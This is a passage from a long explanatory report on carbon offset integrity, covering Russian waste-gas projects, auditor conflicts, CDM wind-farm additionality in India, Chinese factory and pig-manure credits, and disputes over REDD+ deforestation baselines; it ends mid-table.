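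The projects that scored well destroyed nitrous oxide (N2O), a greenhouse gas that forms when factories make nitric acid for fertilizer. As with HFC-23, a factory has no reason to pay for destroying it without a regulation or a carbon price. Most western European governments set baselines of 1.85 to 2.5 kilograms of N2O per tonne of acid, based on EU pollution standards. Many of the plants had been emitting more than that, so the projects probably earned too few credits. A German operator sued for a baseline of 4.5 kilograms and lost. Eastern European governments mostly used the plants' own past emissions, which gave baselines of 4.3 to 13.5 kilograms.

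All the eastern hosts had large surpluses of emission allowances, so the pattern fits the idea that governments were careful only when mistakes would hurt them. Germany, which did not expect a surplus, approved 25 projects and rejected 45. Sweden and Poland were exceptions. Sweden had no surplus but also set high baselines, while Poland expected a large surplus, yet 70% of its credits came from N2O projects, which the researchers rated highly.

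### Auditors chosen by the seller

JI developers, like those in the CDM, chose and paid the firms that audited their projects. The UN committee accredited these auditors but could discipline them only for Track 2 work. Most host countries let the same firms audit Track 1 projects, where no authority could suspend them for poor work.

The auditor Bureau Veritas checked projects that earned 78% of all credits, and its share of the work grew as the scheme neared its end. In the sample, 77% of the projects whose design documents it had approved made implausible additionality claims, compared with 12% of projects approved by other auditors. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* (2015) reports that the company was not yet aware of the study when asked for comment on the day of publication, and said it would aim to respond.

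The comparison covers only 54 projects, and the auditors did not receive similar ones. Bureau Veritas carried out 99% of the verifications for the coal heaps, so its record partly reflects which developers hired it. Weak projects may have sought out a lenient auditor. Developers told Kollmuss and colleagues that auditors known for close scrutiny usually charged more, which gave sellers another reason to avoid them. One developer complained to the UN committee about lax checks by Bureau Veritas, but the committee could do nothing because the projects were in Track 1.

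### The Russian plants that dropped their caps

The Russian waste gas projects are a better test of how companies respond to a baseline rule, because the rule changed while the plants stayed the same. The KCKK Polymer site in the Kirov region and the HaloPolymer site in Perm both made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment, and lost some of the SF6 as waste. Under the Kyoto rules, a tonne of SF6 counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

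Three of the four plants began earning credits in 2008 under the CDM's AM0001 method, which capped the amount of waste that could earn credits. In June 2011 the operators rewrote their monitoring plans, removed the caps and backdated the change to January 2010. A credit then sold for more than €10, far more than it cost to destroy the gas. According to Kollmuss and colleagues, waste jumped in the second quarter of 2011 above any level in the plants' records or forecasts, and it stayed there. The increase came mostly from more waste per tonne of product, so higher sales can't explain it.

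The fourth plant, which made SF6 at Perm, never had a cap. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the plant's waste was 2% of its useful output before crediting began and reached 16.9% in 2008–2010. For every 100 tonnes of SF6 made for sale, destroying all the waste would have earned about 48,000 credits at the old ratio and about 404,000 at the new one.

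The company drew up that project in 2011 and 2012 and backdated its claims to 2008, so the 16.9% covers years that had already passed, and some of the rise could be generous reporting. Russia's national inventory recorded 28 to 53 tonnes of SF6 emissions a year before 2008, while the two SF6 projects claimed to destroy 93 to 199 tonnes a year. Whether the rise was real or only reported, it produced excess credits. The researchers estimate the excess at the four plants at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without caps.

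It is hard to think of another reason for waste to rise at each plant just when producing more of it became profitable. The plants were not independent, though, since the Kirov site later took the HaloPolymer name too. European Rubber Journal's *Sales jump 79% in 2011 at HaloPolymer* (2012) reports that the company's net profit rose nearly sixfold in the year the caps were removed, and that HaloPolymer attributed its sales growth to higher production and the Kyoto Protocol.

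The auditing was also poor. The original documents stated that the sites had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before JI, which lowered the baseline, and the auditor Det Norske Veritas confirmed this. The 2011 documents stated that the sites had burned none before JI, and Bureau Veritas confirmed that. Bureau Veritas also passed reports in which a site had burned more HFC-23 than it had produced.

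Kollmuss told the BBC that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing. In the same report, BBC Online's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre denied that projects had broken the rules. He said that auditors had validated all the projects and that the projects had proved their additionality. He may be right about the rules, since the Russian government set them under Track 1.

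## Wind farms, factories and pig farms under the investment test

Unlike a furnace that burns HFC-23, a wind farm sells electricity as well as credits, so it may be profitable without them. This doubt applies to much of the CDM. Calel and colleagues report that hydropower and wind account for about half of the credits expected from the scheme by 2030. Developers of such projects could use the investment test to show that they needed credits.

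### How the test works

A project's internal rate of return is the yearly interest rate at which the income over its life would exactly pay back its cost. The developer estimates this rate first without credits, then with the expected income from them. The project counts as additional if the first rate is below the benchmark, the lowest return that would attract an investor, and the second is above it.

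Suppose a plant costs 100 and earns 12 a year for 20 years. Its return is about 10.3%, so nobody would build it if the benchmark were 12%. Credits worth 2 a year raise its income to 14 and its return to about 12.7%, so the plant passes the test.

Now suppose the owner privately expects to earn 14 a year from electricity alone. The plant would return 12.7% without credits and should get none. If the owner reports 12, one-seventh less, the documents look exactly like those of the plant that needed credits. With the credits, the owner's real return is about 15%.

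A smaller change would also be enough. Reporting either an income of 13.3, which is 5% too low, or a cost of 105 puts the return just under 12%. An owner could also report the true figures and argue for a benchmark of 13%. None of this has to be fraud, because a developer forecasting 20 years of wind and prices can easily be 5% out, and one who wants the credits has little reason to choose the higher income estimate.

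The rules also require a sensitivity analysis, in which the developer shows how far an assumption would have to change before the project paid without credits. The owner who reported 12 can show that income would have to rise by nearly 12%. The owner created this apparently comfortable margin by starting from the false figure.

According to Calel and colleagues, developers often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind their calculations. Even when developers supplied everything, the authorities that registered projects could not verify the results.

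### Tariffs and subsidies

Governments can change the result of the test without anyone misreporting anything. Indian states fixed the price paid to wind farms for their power. The national government added 0.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour for farms of at least 5 megawatts. It also let owners write off the cost of a farm against tax quickly, at a rate of 100% from 1994, 80% from 2002 and zero from 2012.

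The state price averaged about 3.5 rupees, so a developer who left out the 0.5 rupee supplement would understate a farm's income by about 12%. If the example plant's income of 14 included such a supplement, leaving it out would lower the reported income to 12.3 and the calculated return to less than 11%, and the plant would pass as additional.

There is a good case for counting government support in the investment test, because investors receive the money and a wind farm that is profitable with it would be built without credits. But if support counts, a country that starts to support wind power makes its wind farms ineligible for credits, so a government that wants credit income does better to offer no support.

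Suppose a state cuts its tariff so that the plant earns 12 instead of 14, because it knows that credits will make up the difference. Every such plant in the state now fails the benchmark on accurate figures, but the credits have only saved the state money without adding any wind power. An outsider who sees only the low tariff can't tell whether the state chose it for that reason, and the baseline then depends on what the government would have paid if the CDM had never existed.

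Calel and colleagues could not identify any wind farm in China without CDM support. Perhaps no Chinese farm would have been profitable on the available tariffs alone, or perhaps every developer who could claim credits did so. Their method cannot distinguish between these explanations without unsupported farms for comparison. India had many farms both with and without CDM support.

### Registered farms and their unsubsidized neighbours

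Calel and colleagues checked whether a wind farm that received credits was more profitable than one built without them. This let them avoid the investment test, because they didn't have to estimate whether either farm was profitable. If investors were willing to build the less profitable farm without credits, they would also have built the more profitable one.

They applied this to pairs of Indian wind farms from the same state and year, which faced the same tariffs and taxes. They counted a registered farm as one that would have been built anyway if at least one unregistered farm was no larger, at a site no windier and no closer to a grid connection. Planning fees average nearly 8% of the up-front cost and are largely fixed, so a larger farm is cheaper per megawatt. A windier site produces more power from the same turbines, and a shorter connection needs less cable and loses less electricity.

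The researchers took their list of wind farms from Bloomberg New Energy Finance and matched it to the CDM applications. They located each farm by village, estimated its output from hourly weather records and the specifications of a common turbine, and used a map of substations to calculate its distance from the grid.

Two wind farms were completed in Gujarat in 2011. The one at Jangi had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts and was registered under the CDM. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits. The Surajbari site yielded about 5% less power per megawatt and was three miles further from the nearest substation. Since Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi very probably was too.

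The data covered 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered with the CDM. For 257 of these (54%), at least one inferior farm had gone ahead without credits. Those 257 received 52% of the credits, about 27 million of an estimated 53 million. (In the 2021 working paper, the count was 265 of 472 farms, with the same 52% of credits.) The UN database lacked credit figures for about half the farms, mostly small ones, so the researchers estimated them from capacity. Assuming instead that those farms received no credits gives 21 million of 41 million, about the same share.

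If the method's assumptions hold, 52% is a minimum. A registered farm with no inferior neighbour might still have been profitable without credits, and any farm missing from the data can only reduce the count. Analysts had expected the CDM to do well in India. India had almost no wind power at the turn of the century, and experts thought high up-front costs were holding it back.

### How much depends on size

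The result assumes that farms built in the same state and year differ in no other way that matters for profit. To test this, the researchers narrowed the comparison in many ways. They also compared the CDM with a lottery. In each of 100,000 random draws, they registered as many farms per year as the Board had, then checked how many credits went to farms that had an inferior unsubsidized neighbour.

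| Comparison | Share of registered farms that would have gone ahead | Their credits, in millions | Draws in which a lottery wasted fewer credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 54% | 27.0 | 99.6% |
| Only farms in the same district | 30% | 12.8 | 82% |
| Only farms in the same village | 13% | 4.2 | 70% |
| Only turbines from the same manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 | 59% |
| Only developers with an earlier CDM project | 34% | 17.5 | 70% |
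| Two inferior farms needed, not one | 31% | 14.4 | 80% |
| Only farms of the same capacity | 10% | 2.5 | 98% |
| Only the capacity that would have gone ahead anyway | 54% | 8.3 | 28% |

Much of the fall in the count occurs because many villages and districts do not have both registered and unregistered farms. A narrower comparison therefore finds fewer matches whether or not the farms needed help. The lottery column is more informative because the random draws also lose matches for this reason.

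The same-capacity row shows that most of the result comes from size. This is the result's weakest point, since a large farm also needs a large loan, which a developer might not have been able to raise without the promise of credits. Calel and colleagues partly address this in the last row, where they assume that without credits each farm would have gone ahead only at the size of the largest inferior farm built without them. Counting only the credits for that part as wasted leaves 8.3 million, about a sixth of the total. On this assumption, credits would have caused most of the capacity, and the CDM would have beaten the lottery in about seven draws out of ten. The researchers consider the assumption far too generous, because bigger wind farms are cheaper per megawatt. American diplomatic cables also reported that developers had to secure loans before they applied to the CDM.

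Another check supports the method. The researchers could not match about 200 approved Indian projects to any farm that was built. If developers dropped these projects because they were unprofitable even with credits, few should look better than the unsubsidized farms. Only 6.8% did, compared with 54% of the registered farms that were built. The test isn't conclusive, because some of the 200 may have been built in a form too different to recognize, but the gap would be hard to explain if size, wind and distance had little to do with profit.

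The researchers also allowed for some feature of the farms that the authorities could see but they could not. Even if that feature raised a farm's odds of registration tenfold, a lottery would have wasted fewer credits about 70% of the time.

A lottery can beat the CDM only if registration went disproportionately to farms that didn't need it. That is adverse selection again, but the cost of applying may have contributed. A small farm on a poor site, the kind most likely to need help, may not earn enough credits to cover that cost.

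### What the other farms would have to achieve

The remaining 219 farms, which received about 25 million credits, could in theory make up for the loss. But even if all of them were additional, each of their credits would have to represent 2.12 tonnes to cover the whole 53 million.

That could happen if these farms had helped others to follow, by training engineers or giving lenders confidence. Calel and colleagues calculate that half of India's unregistered wind capacity would have to exist because of them. Their comparison doesn't measure such effects, so they can't rule this out, but they found little sign of it. Farms that would have been built without credits can't help make up the difference, because their effects on others would have happened without credits too.

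The study's most widely quoted figure is an estimate for the whole CDM. Buyers could emit an extra 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if every type of project received unneeded credits at the same rate as the Indian wind farms, and nothing made up for it. That rate is unlikely to apply exactly to every type, since the HFC-23 projects, for example, almost certainly needed their credits.

The estimate of 6.1 billion also counts credits forecast for 2030, most of which were never issued. It matches 52% of the 11.8 billion credits that Calel and colleagues forecast in their 2021 working paper. The published article lowered the forecast to 10.65 billion but kept the 6.1 billion, although 52% of the new total is about 5.5 billion. The CDM has issued 2.4 billion credits, and the same rate would give about 1.2 billion.

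### How the good farms got through

The Jangi farm's own application described its advantages, and three groups of officials and auditors could have acted on that information. Calel and colleagues examined what each group did.

The Indian authority chose projects for their contribution to sustainable development. According to an American cable from 2008, its member secretary, who then also chaired the CDM's Executive Board, admitted in public that the authority took "the 'project developer at his word'" on additionality. A large wind farm on a windy site contributes more clean power than a small one on a poor site, so choosing on that basis favoured the farms least likely to need credits.

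The auditors then asked for registration of practically every project that a host country had approved. Four firms handled more than 70% of the applications. In 2009 an outside organization graded the main auditors from A to F and gave one of these four a D, one an E and two an F.

That left the Executive Board, which had ten members. Between September 2004 and December 2013 it received 7,808 requests and approved over 95% of them. It averaged about five decisions every working day, and nearly 15 a day in the last year of Kyoto's first commitment period.

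Some Indian applications failed before reaching the Board, and the researchers matched 124 of them to farms that were built anyway, so those farms plainly did not need credits. Yet only 43% of them had an inferior unsubsidized neighbour, compared with 54% of the registered farms. The Indian authority's choices therefore appear to have made the pool of projects worse.

### Chinese factories that grew

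Many other CDM projects were upgrades inside factories, such as equipment that recovers waste heat. A project like this can need the credits, and so pass the investment test, without lowering emissions.

Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied Chinese manufacturers that sold CDM credits. Most of the projects recovered waste gas or heat, improved energy efficiency or switched fuels. Their VoxDev summary, *Paying to pollute* (2025), explains that they linked CDM records to government data on each firm's fuel use, emissions and output, and compared the sellers with matched firms that had no project.

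The firms had projected in their applications that emissions would fall by 20%. Over four years, emissions rose by 49% at the registered firms and by 25% at firms whose proposals the Board had rejected. Emissions per unit of output stayed flat, so the increase came from firms producing more.

Chen and colleagues attribute 14 of the 49 percentage points to the projects, which made production cheaper and so encouraged firms to expand. They attribute the other 35 to selection. Firms that expect to grow have the most use for new equipment, so they were more likely to apply and to win approval. The estimates come from a model of firms' investment decisions and the Board's review. They imply that a firm that started at 100 tonnes would have added about 35 tonnes anyway and added 14 more because of the upgrade, while the developer had forecast a cut of 20.

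The 49% is observed, but how it is split depends on the model. The rise at rejected firms is consistent with selection, since those firms had also wanted to invest. That rise does not confirm the 14 points, because some rejected firms may have installed the equipment without credits.

If the split is roughly right, the projects behind the credits raised emissions in China instead of cutting them, and European buyers used the credits to emit more as well. The economists estimate that the trade gained the Chinese firms $7 a tonne and the European buyers $14, and caused $89 a tonne in climate damage.

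A different kind of selection undermines baselines based on past emissions, because firms whose emissions are already falling have the most to gain. Liu and Martin (2016) looked for that pattern among Indian manufacturers with over 600 CDM projects. After allowing for size and industry, they found no evidence that applicants were more likely to have had falling emissions before they applied. The Chinese result doesn't contradict theirs, since the firms that joined there were the growing ones.

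Cheaper production in one factory can also change what other firms do. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) models an economy in which clean energy earns credits and competes with fossil energy for capital and customers. Paying for credits shifts prices throughout the economy, and in many cases total emissions fell by less than the credited amount, even when every project was additional. In some cases emissions rose.

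The model also allows for errors in the other direction. An owner who would have built a wind farm anyway may still run it harder when the credit price rises, perhaps by cutting maintenance downtime. The extra power really does reduce emissions, but a regulator who has classed the whole farm as non-additional would miss that reduction. These results come from a theoretical model with plausible figures for the American economy, so they show what could happen but not how often.

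### Pig farms that left out their savings

The private registries still use the investment test. Verra and Gold Standard let developers use a CDM method for livestock manure, ACM0010, together with a CDM tool for proving additionality. Between 2006 and 2021, developers proposed only 34 projects under the method. They then proposed 102 more, 96 of them at pig farms in China.

Most pig farms flush manure into open ponds, where it rots without air and gives off methane. The projects cover the ponds or use closed tanks called digesters, and burn the gas. Some just flare it, but many use it to heat the barns or generate electricity, which saves the farm from buying coal or power. Those savings are part of the project's return, and leaving them out makes the project look less profitable than it is.

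In April 2026, Badgley and Chay of CarbonPlan, a California nonprofit that studies climate programmes, published *Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects*. They found 97 Chinese pig projects with public documents, of which 74 gave enough data to check whether the farm had left energy savings out of its investment test. In 49 of those, the farm said it would use energy from the gas but left out the savings. In the other 25, the farm either had no useful energy from the gas or had counted the savings.

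For each of the 49 they needed three figures:

- How much the farms spend on energy, from Chinese government statistics on the cost of electricity and coal per pig in each province.
- How much energy the project would supply, from its own documents.
- How much extra income a year the project needed to reach its benchmark, which for most was a return of 9.5%.

The developer's own investment test showed how much extra income the project needed. If the project would save the farms more than that each year, it did not need credits.

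One project certified by Gold Standard covers eight farms in Guangdong province with 914,184 pigs. The farms would spend 12.86 million yuan a year on electricity at the provincial average of 14.07 yuan per pig. The project's generators would produce 59,435 megawatt-hours a year, enough to meet all of that demand if power costs 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The developer expected 19.8 million yuan a year from selling fertilizer made from the manure, and wrote that the project would pay without credits if those sales rose by 17.46%, or 3.46 million yuan. The electricity savings could be almost four times that increase. The project had already received 701,764 credits, and the developer expected 423,531 a year.

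Some of the electricity runs the manure treatment equipment, which leaves less for the barns. But Badgley and Chay calculate that even if the barns used just a fifth of the electricity, the savings would exceed the 3.46 million yuan the project needed.

Counting the savings made 18 of the 74 projects (24%) non-additional. These projects are large and account for 31% of the expected credits, or 5.95 million of 19.2 million a year. If all 23 projects without enough data were additional, the non-additional share of credits would be 22%.

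The method probably misses some non-additional projects. It classed 14 of the 22 projects that generated electricity as non-additional, compared with four of the 27 that produced only heat. Badgley and Chay assumed that heat could replace only coal, and official statistics record no coal use on pig farms in nine of the 20 provinces. One heat project in Henan was meant to replace a coal boiler, according to its documents, but it counted as additional because the statistics record no coal use on pig farms there. When the researchers also let heat replace up to 10% of a farm's electricity costs, the number of non-additional heat projects doubled to eight.

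Badgley and Chay may also have overcounted non-additional credits, because they assumed that the barns would use as much of the energy as they could. No developer stated exactly how much the barns would use. The results for individual projects are less certain than the total. With official cost data from 2024 instead of 2021, the share of non-additional credits was 28%, but nine projects changed category.

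The developers' figures were often inconsistent too. The extra income a project needs can be calculated from its cash flow or its sensitivity analysis, and the two results should agree. Badgley and Chay (2026), in *Offset project paperwork should be internally consistent. It's not*, report that the results differed by more than 15% in 63% of projects. Where both were available, they used the higher figure, which made a project more likely to pass. They cannot say how the differences arose, but an auditor comparing two numbers from the same documents should have noticed them.

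The CDM tool doesn't explicitly require developers to count every significant saving, which may be why one developer included the money saved on coal while 49 left out their energy savings. In Dialogue Earth's *Doubts cast over pig farm methane credits in China*, Quirin Oberpriller of the Swiss consultancy INFRAS said that claiming to cut emissions with the gas while omitting the savings was "obviously flawed".

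Gold Standard told Dialogue Earth that it would review the study and that it judges additionality on financial, technical and operational factors together. Verra said it would look into specific projects if required, but objected that provincial averages ignore differences in farm size, layout and fixed electricity costs. That objection is fair for the close cases, as the nine projects that changed category show, but much weaker for the Guangdong project, where the average would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly four.

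Chinese policy complicates the baseline for pig farms too. The agriculture ministry has encouraged farms to treat manure since at least the 2010s and has paid for demonstration projects. The government wants farms to reuse more than 85% of livestock manure by 2030, and it tightened environmental rules after a 2018 outbreak of African swine fever led to the loss of about half the country's pigs. Fred Gale, a former economist at the US Department of Agriculture, doubts that officials would approve a new farm without some facility for using manure. If he is right, a digester could be the only legal option at a new farm and so fail the CDM's test, however much money it lost.

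However, many breeders were losing money while they rebuilt their herds, and Even Pay of the research firm Trivium China is not sure they could have found the cash for these projects without credits. A farm in that position might need credits to build a digester that would pay for itself over time, and the investment test would wrongly reject the project even if every saving were counted.

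## Credits for protecting tropical forests (REDD+)

A factory that applies for credits has records of its own past emissions. Verra credits only land that has been forest for at least ten years, so the land's recent record shows almost no clearing, and the developer has to forecast future clearing from what happened elsewhere.

REDD+ stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, and the plus covers other ways of keeping carbon in forests. REDD+ projects pay for patrols, for farming that needs less new land, or for work with local communities. Governments left avoided deforestation out of the CDM largely because they doubted that anyone could guarantee the credits (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*). The projects sold credits to voluntary buyers instead, and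 they now supply nearly a quarter of the voluntary market.

### How a project earned its credits

Most projects used one of four Verra methods, numbered VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015. The basic steps were the same:

1. The developer chose a reference region, where people were clearing forest for the same reasons that supposedly threatened the project.
2. It used satellite images to measure how much forest the region had lost, usually over about ten years.
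3. It projected that loss forward as an average or a trend and assigned part of it to the project area. This forecast was the baseline, and it normally stayed fixed for ten years.
4. Once the project was running, the developer measured the forest actually lost, subtracted it from the forecast and multiplied the difference by the carbon stored in each hectare.

Projects earned credits for the emission reductions left after a deduction for leakage. Verra also held back some of the credits as insurance against later fires or clearing. As in the CDM, an auditor hired by the developer checked the baseline.

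Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares, each storing 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and loses 100 hectares a year. Leaving leakage aside, its credits depend on the record the developer starts from:

| Record behind the forecast | Yearly loss in that record | Forecast loss in the project | Credits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote forest, last ten years | 0.2% | 200 hectares | 50,000 |
| Forest near a road, last five years | 0.6% | 600 hectares | 250,000 |
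| Forest near a road, last ten years | 1.0% | 1,000 hectares | 450,000 |

The forest and the work done to protect it are the same in every row. If the forest would have lost the same 100 hectares a year without the project, the project should earn no credits.

Verra's rules only loosely limited the choice of reference region. Three of the methods required the region to resemble the project area on features such as slope and elevation, generally to within 10% to 30%. VM0009 set no such range. One VM0009 project, number 934 in Verra's registry, is in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its reference region was about 650 kilometres away and was apparently more populated and closer to major markets.

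VM0007 and VM0015, the most popular methods, also used a computer model to rank every patch of forest by its risk of being cleared. They assigned the forecast loss to the riskiest patches first and counted only the loss inside the project's boundary towards its baseline. Developers could choose among many models, which often disagreed about where the risk was. They had to test the models against past clearing, but West et al. (2025) cite a review of nine projects in which the best score was 11.7% out of a possible 100%, and three scored below 1%.

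West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, measured how much this freedom mattered. They took one project from each of the four methods and built seven alternative baselines per project, using options the methods allowed.

| Project | Method its developer used | Official baseline, hectares lost | Range of the seven alternatives |
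|---|---|---|---|
| 1112, Brazil (to 2018) | VM0007 | 4,547 | 363 to 8,713 |
| 1396, Colombia (to 2020) | VM0006 | 8,735 | 931 to 3,166 |
| 934, DR Congo (to 2020) | VM0009 | 66,896 (estimated) | 11,271 to 60,512 |
| 944, Peru (to 2017) | VM0015 | 26,528 | 3,092 to 77,943 |

On average, a project's highest alternative baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were lower than their project's official baseline. Differences in forest data explain some of the gap between the alternatives and the official baselines. But the seven alternatives for each project used the same data, so the spread among them comes from the methods.

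Projects also made small deductions for leakage. West et al. (2025) report that 75 projects deducted an average of 2.6% for people moving their clearing elsewhere and 4.4% for effects on timber and farm markets. A separate review of the forest sector estimated average leakage at 39.6%, with estimates ranging from below zero to 100%.

### Checking the forecasts against similar forests

Researchers can later check what happened in similar forests that had no project. One way is to use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas chosen to match the project area before the project began.

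Suppose the project area used to lose 0.3% of its forest a year, while area A lost 0.2% and area B lost 0.6%. A mix of three-quarters A and one-quarter B also lost 0.3%. The government then starts enforcing its forest laws, and clearing halves in both A and B. The mix now loses 0.15% a year, and the project area loses 0.1%. Measured against the mix, a project of 100,000 hectares saves 50 hectares a year. A developer who had forecast that the old rate would continue would claim 200.

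The researchers also match features such as slope and distance to towns. They run the same calculation on areas that never had a project, and these placebo tests show how large a gap can arise by chance.

In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, West, Börner and colleagues (2020) applied the method to 12 projects, using registered rural properties to build the controls. Only four projects consistently lost less forest than their controls, and only one of those, Maísa, had a larger gap than the placebo tests produced. Even at Maísa, nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits issued by 2017 might not have been additional.

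Brazil had reduced deforestation across the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, but most of the baselines assumed that earlier rates would continue. So a baseline could be far too high even if the developer had used the historical figures honestly.

The Suruí project, in an indigenous territory, was an exception. Its developers built their baseline with local participation, and the synthetic control lost more forest than that baseline predicted. The control was a poor match, so the comparison is uncertain. The project still failed to keep out illegal loggers and miners, and it had one of the largest forest losses in the sample.

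*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, none of which had seen a fall in clearing like Brazil's. This time, the control for each project was a mix of circular areas, each the size of the project, from anywhere in the same country.

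The published version found some evidence of reduced clearing at only eight of 26 sites, according to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*. For the 18 projects with enough published information to compare credits, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers could match 5.4 million of them, or 6%, to real reductions. Buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects by November 2021.

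Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) seemed to reach a more favourable conclusion in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*. They compared 30-metre squares of forest inside 40 projects in nine countries with squares outside the projects. The matched squares were in the same country and type of forest, and had similar elevation, slope, and distance to towns and recent clearing. In the first five years, the projects lost 47% less forest than the matched squares, and 34 of the 40 lost less than their own matched squares.

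Both results can be right. Suppose a forest would have lost 400 hectares a year without a project and loses 200 with one. The project has halved the clearing. But if the developer forecast a loss of 2,200 hectares a year, it claims credit for saving 2,000, and only a tenth of those credits are real.

Over five years the 40 projects saved only 66,754 hectares, about 0.8% of their combined area. Seven projects in countries with rapid deforestation produced 74% of the savings on about a fifth of the land. Most of the other projects protected forest that few people were clearing.

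### What the critics got right

Drawing on these three studies, the *Guardian* reported in January 2023 that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. Verra replied that the two West studies were "patently unreliable" but accepted most of Guizar-Coutiño's. When the six-country study came out, Verra repeated its objections in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the six-country study to be retracted or heavily revised.

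Some of these critics had ties to the industry, but their arguments are specific enough to check. One of Mitchard's co-authors sat on a Verra advisory group, and another worked for Conservation International, whose Peruvian branch wrote the official description of Project 944.

Verra objected that the control areas were chosen on simple physical features and often lay hundreds of kilometres away, where people farm differently and sell to other markets. Some Colombian projects had controls on the other side of the Andes. For Project 934 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is in dense rainforest, Mitchard and colleagues found that three of the four control areas were in savanna woodland. The fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project was meant to stop logging, and a logging concession covered its whole area but none of the controls.

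In a re-run of the six-country analysis, 24 of 30 sites failed stricter tests of whether their controls tracked the project areas before the projects began. Dropping one filter from the selection of controls reversed the result for seven sites. The estimate for one Colombian project changed from 7,000 hectares saved to a loss 2,500 hectares greater than its control's.

These criticisms are valid, and they make the six-country study a poor guide to any single project. But they don't show that the developers' baselines were sound. Project 934's own reference region was about as far from the project as the control that Mitchard and colleagues criticized.

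**Data.** The six-country study used Global Forest Change, a worldwide satellite map that misses some clearing and marks some intact forest as cleared. Mitchard and colleagues showed that if the error rates are the same in the project and the control, then:

measured saving = true saving × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In wet tropical forest, the map's makers estimate that it detects 83% of cleared forest and wrongly marks 0.2% of standing forest as cleared. A project that saved 1,000 hectares would therefore appear to have saved 828. In dry African woodland, another study estimated these rates at 19% and 8%, so the same project would appear to have saved only 110 hectares.

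The correction for wet forest would raise the share of real credits only from 6% to about 7%. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) later tested the broader claim that public maps miss clearing that developers' own maps detect. They compared a European Union satellite map with the developers' figures for 36 project areas. The public map showed more clearing, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. They couldn't repeat the test in the reference regions, because project documents didn't report the clearing there. The European map also covers only moist forest, so the test doesn't settle the objection for Africa's dry woodlands.

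Verra also complained that the Brazilian study had coarsened its images to 250-metre squares, which are too large to show small clearings. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues used finer images for the same 12 projects and found less clearing than in the controls at 11 of them, while the Brazilian study found this at only four. The two studies also chose and measured their controls differently, so image resolution may explain only part of the difference.

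Verra's most important argument was that satellite data can't show why a particular forest is in danger. A land dispute or a new logging plan may threaten one valley and not the next. If developers choose forests that face such threats, comparing them with controls matched on slope and distance will understate how much deforestation the projects prevented.

Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested whether a hidden threat to the forests could explain over-crediting by asking how strong it would have to be. The method comes from the dispute over smoking. When the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a shared genetic trait might explain both smoking and lung cancer, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers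 as among non-smokers, and no such trait was known.

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues could compare claimed and estimated savings at 23 projects. Five had claimed less than the estimate and 18 had claimed more. For forests, the strongest known factor is accessibility, measured as travel time to the nearest town. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would close the gap at only five of the 18, leaving 13 that had still claimed too much. A factor three times as strong would leave six.

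Local threats could therefore explain the gap at some projects, but probably not across the whole group. The test doesn't rule out other errors in the researchers' models. From what is known about location, forests in the reference regions were generally under greater threat than those in the projects. Swinfield and colleagues found 17 projects with published maps of their reference regions. In 82% of them, the region included land easier to reach than the most accessible part of the project. The reference regions also had less forest left when the comparison began.

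Mitchard and colleagues also found two errors in the calculation of the 6%. The study had compared its estimates with the 89 million credits that developers forecast, although Verra had issued only about 65 million. It had also counted clearing from before the projects started when converting hectares into tonnes. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Verra likewise stressed that it issues credits only after an auditor has verified the results. Verification affects the total number of credits, but the clearing that a project is said to have prevented still comes from a forecast.

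Finally, the study covered 24 of Verra's 103 registered REDD+ projects, from countries the researchers selected. This was a fair objection to applying its results to the whole market, but newer studies have largely answered it.

### What the larger samples show

*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects with 66 sites in 12 countries. Clearing was significantly lower than in the controls at 21 sites and higher at 11. According to a summary from iDiv, the German research centre where one co-author works, Verra had issued up to 228 million credits to 48 of the projects by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million probably represented real reductions. In Colombia, most projects had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the researchers' estimate. Projects in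 Brazil and Africa did better.

Swinfield and colleagues pooled six evaluations, including those by West, Guizar-Coutiño and Tang. West and Guizar-Coutiño also coauthored the pooled study, so its result isn't independent of their earlier work. Tang's group was separate and reached a similar conclusion.

| Study | Projects | Effect on clearing | Share of claims matched by measured reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
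| West and colleagues (2020) | 12 in Brazil | Clearly lower at 1 | No overall figure |
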